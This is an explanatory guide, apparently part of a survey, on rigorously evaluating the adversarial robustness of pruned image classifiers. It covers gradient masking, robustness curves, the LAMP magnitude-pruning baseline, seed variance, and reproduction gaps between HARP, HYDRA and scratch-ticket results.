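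Randomness can also make a robustness test misleading. RSR, one of the 26 methods in the survey, adds noise inside the network during adversarial training, and its developers tested it with fewer than ten PGD steps. If the noise stays on when the network is in use, an attack needs to average its gradients over many runs, as it would against stochastic activation pruning or a network that switches between tickets. Running the same image through the network twice shows whether the noise is still on, since a network without randomness gives identical scores.

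Gradients may also be blocked if PGD barely reduces accuracy, or if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks failed. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it will catch some of these cases, but a gradient-free attack is usually weaker than one adapted to the network.

Even without such signs, it is worth trying an attack that is not normally used in the literature. *AttackBench* (Cinà, 2025), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, recommends this for new defences to avoid over-optimistic results.

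### Draw a robustness curve

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. PGD and AutoAttack need a separate run for each point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so one run gives the whole curve. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. An image the network already misclassifies has a smallest change of zero.

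In a made-up example, two networks are tested on the same ten images. The smallest changes that cause a misclassification, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 13 for network A, and 0, 0, 2, 3, 7, 9, 10, 14, 15 and 18 for network B.

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 10% | 30% |

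The two networks would appear equally robust in a test at 8/255, although network A is much better against small changes and network B is better against large ones.

None of the 26 methods came with a full curve of this kind, although Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA at a few budgets with PGD. Piras and colleagues drew curves for HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird on CIFAR-10, using a minimum-norm attack called FMN. They tuned its settings for each network on 2,048 images and then attacked the remaining ones. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird usually led in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at every larger budget. (At 99% sparsity, AutoAttack puts HARP ahead of Flying Bird at 8/255 on both architectures.)

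HARP leads at small budgets partly because its clean accuracy, where each curve starts, is higher. At 90% sparsity, the ResNet-18 pruned with HARP starts at 83.38% and the one pruned with HYDRA at 76.74%. By 8/255, HARP has lost 38 points and HYDRA 33, so HYDRA's curve falls more slowly and eventually crosses HARP's. This could reflect how each method trains its networks more than which weights it keeps. Adding the dense networks' curves would help distinguish these explanations, because a difference in training should already be visible before pruning.

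If the attack used to measure a curve misses adversarial examples, the curve will be too high. Extending the curve to very large budgets can reveal this. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so a network that doesn't use randomness must give them all the same answer. That answer is right for only 10% of images on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so accuracy above 10% at that budget means the attack has missed adversarial examples.

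The distances for individual images also show how far pruning moves the decision boundary. Suppose an image needs a change of 9/255 to fool the dense network and 7/255 to fool the pruned one. A test at 8/255 counts it as lost, although the boundary has barely moved. If another image goes from 20/255 to 10/255, the same test records no change. *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier re-evaluation of HYDRA and ADMM, focused on how pruning moves the boundary.

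### Compare with a cheap baseline

A complicated pruning method should do better than a simple one, but Piras and colleagues found that developers rarely made this comparison. Magnitude pruning is a much stronger baseline when it uses LAMP's layer rates than when it prunes every layer at the same rate. The table gives the accuracy of both versions under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and the number of benchmark methods that scored below the LAMP version.

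| Network and sparsity | Magnitude, equal rates | Magnitude, LAMP rates | Methods below LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% | 3 of 10 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57% | 39.94% | 3 of 10 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% | 5 of 10 |
| VGG16, 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% | 5 of 10 |
| VGG16, 95% | 32.47% | 37.81% | 2 of 10 |
| VGG16, 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% | 5 of 10 |

At 99% sparsity, half the methods do worse than this low-compute baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. At that sparsity, TwinRep on ResNet-18 has 36.10% robust accuracy, which is six percentage points above magnitude pruning with equal rates but nearly one point below it with LAMP. HARP, Flying Bird and HYDRA beat the stronger baseline in every row.

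Some of the other methods fall just short of the baseline, and they didn't all start from the same dense network as it did. Anyone testing a new method can avoid that problem by pruning their own dense network with LAMP and fine-tuning it for the same number of epochs.

### Repeat the training

The benchmark trained only one network for each combination of method, dataset, architecture and sparsity, so its results can't show how much of a difference is due to chance. The S2AP experiments include standard deviations. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, Piras and colleagues report 36.10 ± 1.41% for HYDRA and 42.24 ± 0.13% for HARP.

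If ADMM varies about as much as HYDRA, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about two points. HYDRA's 1.6-point lead over ADMM in the benchmark could then easily be due to chance. Establishing a difference of that size with reasonable confidence would take six or seven runs of each method.

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show the effect of other parts of the training setup, which can be larger than the effect of the seed. Three sets of experiments have tested HARP and HYDRA with AutoAttack on the same architecture at the same sparsity.

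| Experiments | Dense, HARP | HARP, 99% | Share kept by HARP | HYDRA, 99% | HARP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP's original paper | 45.30% | 45.58% | 101% | 40.89% | 4.7 |
| Benchmark | 49.48% | 45.50% | 92% | 38.80% | 6.7 |
| S2AP paper | 49.36% | 42.24% | 86% | 36.10% | 6.1 |

Zhao and Wressnegger claim that HARP preserves a network's robustness when it removes 99% of the weights. Their own figures support this, but the two later experiments don't. Misuse of the method is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zhao and Wressnegger also co-wrote the S2AP paper. More likely, their original dense network had less robustness to lose, since at 45.30% it was about four points less robust than the dense networks in the later experiments.

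The re-runs also differ in the sparsity at which the loss occurs. In the benchmark, HARP loses four points by 90% sparsity and no more by 99%. In the S2AP experiments, it loses nothing at 90% (49.47%) and seven points by 99%. Because the benchmark's loss doesn't grow as more weights are removed, it probably comes from the fine-tuning, so the benchmark may understate HARP's performance at 90%. HARP's lead over HYDRA is the most consistent result in the table, although the benchmark's figure includes 2.6 points by which HARP's dense network was already ahead.

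ImageNet gives the same order. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Experiments | HARP, 90% | HYDRA, 90% | HARP, 95% | HYDRA, 95% | HARP, 99% | HYDRA, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP's original paper | 22.57% | 19.88% | – | – | 11.24% | 10.09% |
| Benchmark | 23.35% | 21.36% | 22.88% | 19.71% | 12.56% | 10.37% |
| S2AP paper | 24.05% | 20.13% | 21.12% | 16.43% | 12.92% | 11.40% |

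HARP leads in all eight comparisons, by one to five points. Both methods have very little robustness left at 99% sparsity, whatever the exact threat model, so CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how far one can prune a network for larger images.

HARP has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, but on SVHN with ResNet-18 it reaches only 34.42% at that sparsity, well below TwinRep (43.44%), Robust Bird (42.62%) and Flying Bird (41.80%). Flying Bird's robust accuracy on SVHN rises from 39.81% at 90% sparsity to 47.43% at 95%, then falls to 41.80% at 99%. Removing more weights shouldn't cause such a rise and fall, and each setting was run only once, so these rankings are very uncertain.

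### When results can't be reproduced

Sometimes a re-run differs so much from the published result that random variation can't plausibly explain it. MAD fell five points short in the benchmark. Scratch tickets fell much further short, with Piras and colleagues getting an accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 15 points below the published one. SR-GKP and Bayesian connectivity sampling did not work on their networks at all.

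Scratch tickets are more puzzling because the S2AP experiments retested them and got very different results. The table shows both sets of results at 90% sparsity, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and data | Benchmark | S2AP paper |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60.92% / 14.31% | 69.32% / 34.42% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 75.81% / 26.99% | 23.36% / 13.17% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 79.89% / 34.15% | 83.65% / 44.07% |
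| VGG16, SVHN | 88.74% / 43.99% | 34.21% / 18.78% |

The S2AP paper has much better results on ResNet-18 and much worse ones on VGG16, on both datasets. Fu and colleagues, who introduced scratch tickets, reported about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity. The best re-run on that architecture is 13 points lower, and a stronger attack usually lowers accuracy by only about four. The search for a mask over random weights seems very sensitive to settings such as the initial weights or the length of the search. Until someone identifies which settings matter, neither the original result nor the re-runs give a reliable estimate of how well the method works.

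A failed reproduction doesn't show whether the original figure was wrong or the new run was poor. If the original saved network were available, anyone could attack it without repeating the training, which would resolve much of this uncertainty. Piras and colleagues accept saved networks and new methods on a public leaderboard. A developer describes the method, runs the benchmark's evaluation code on the saved networks and submits the results, which the maintainers check before adding them.
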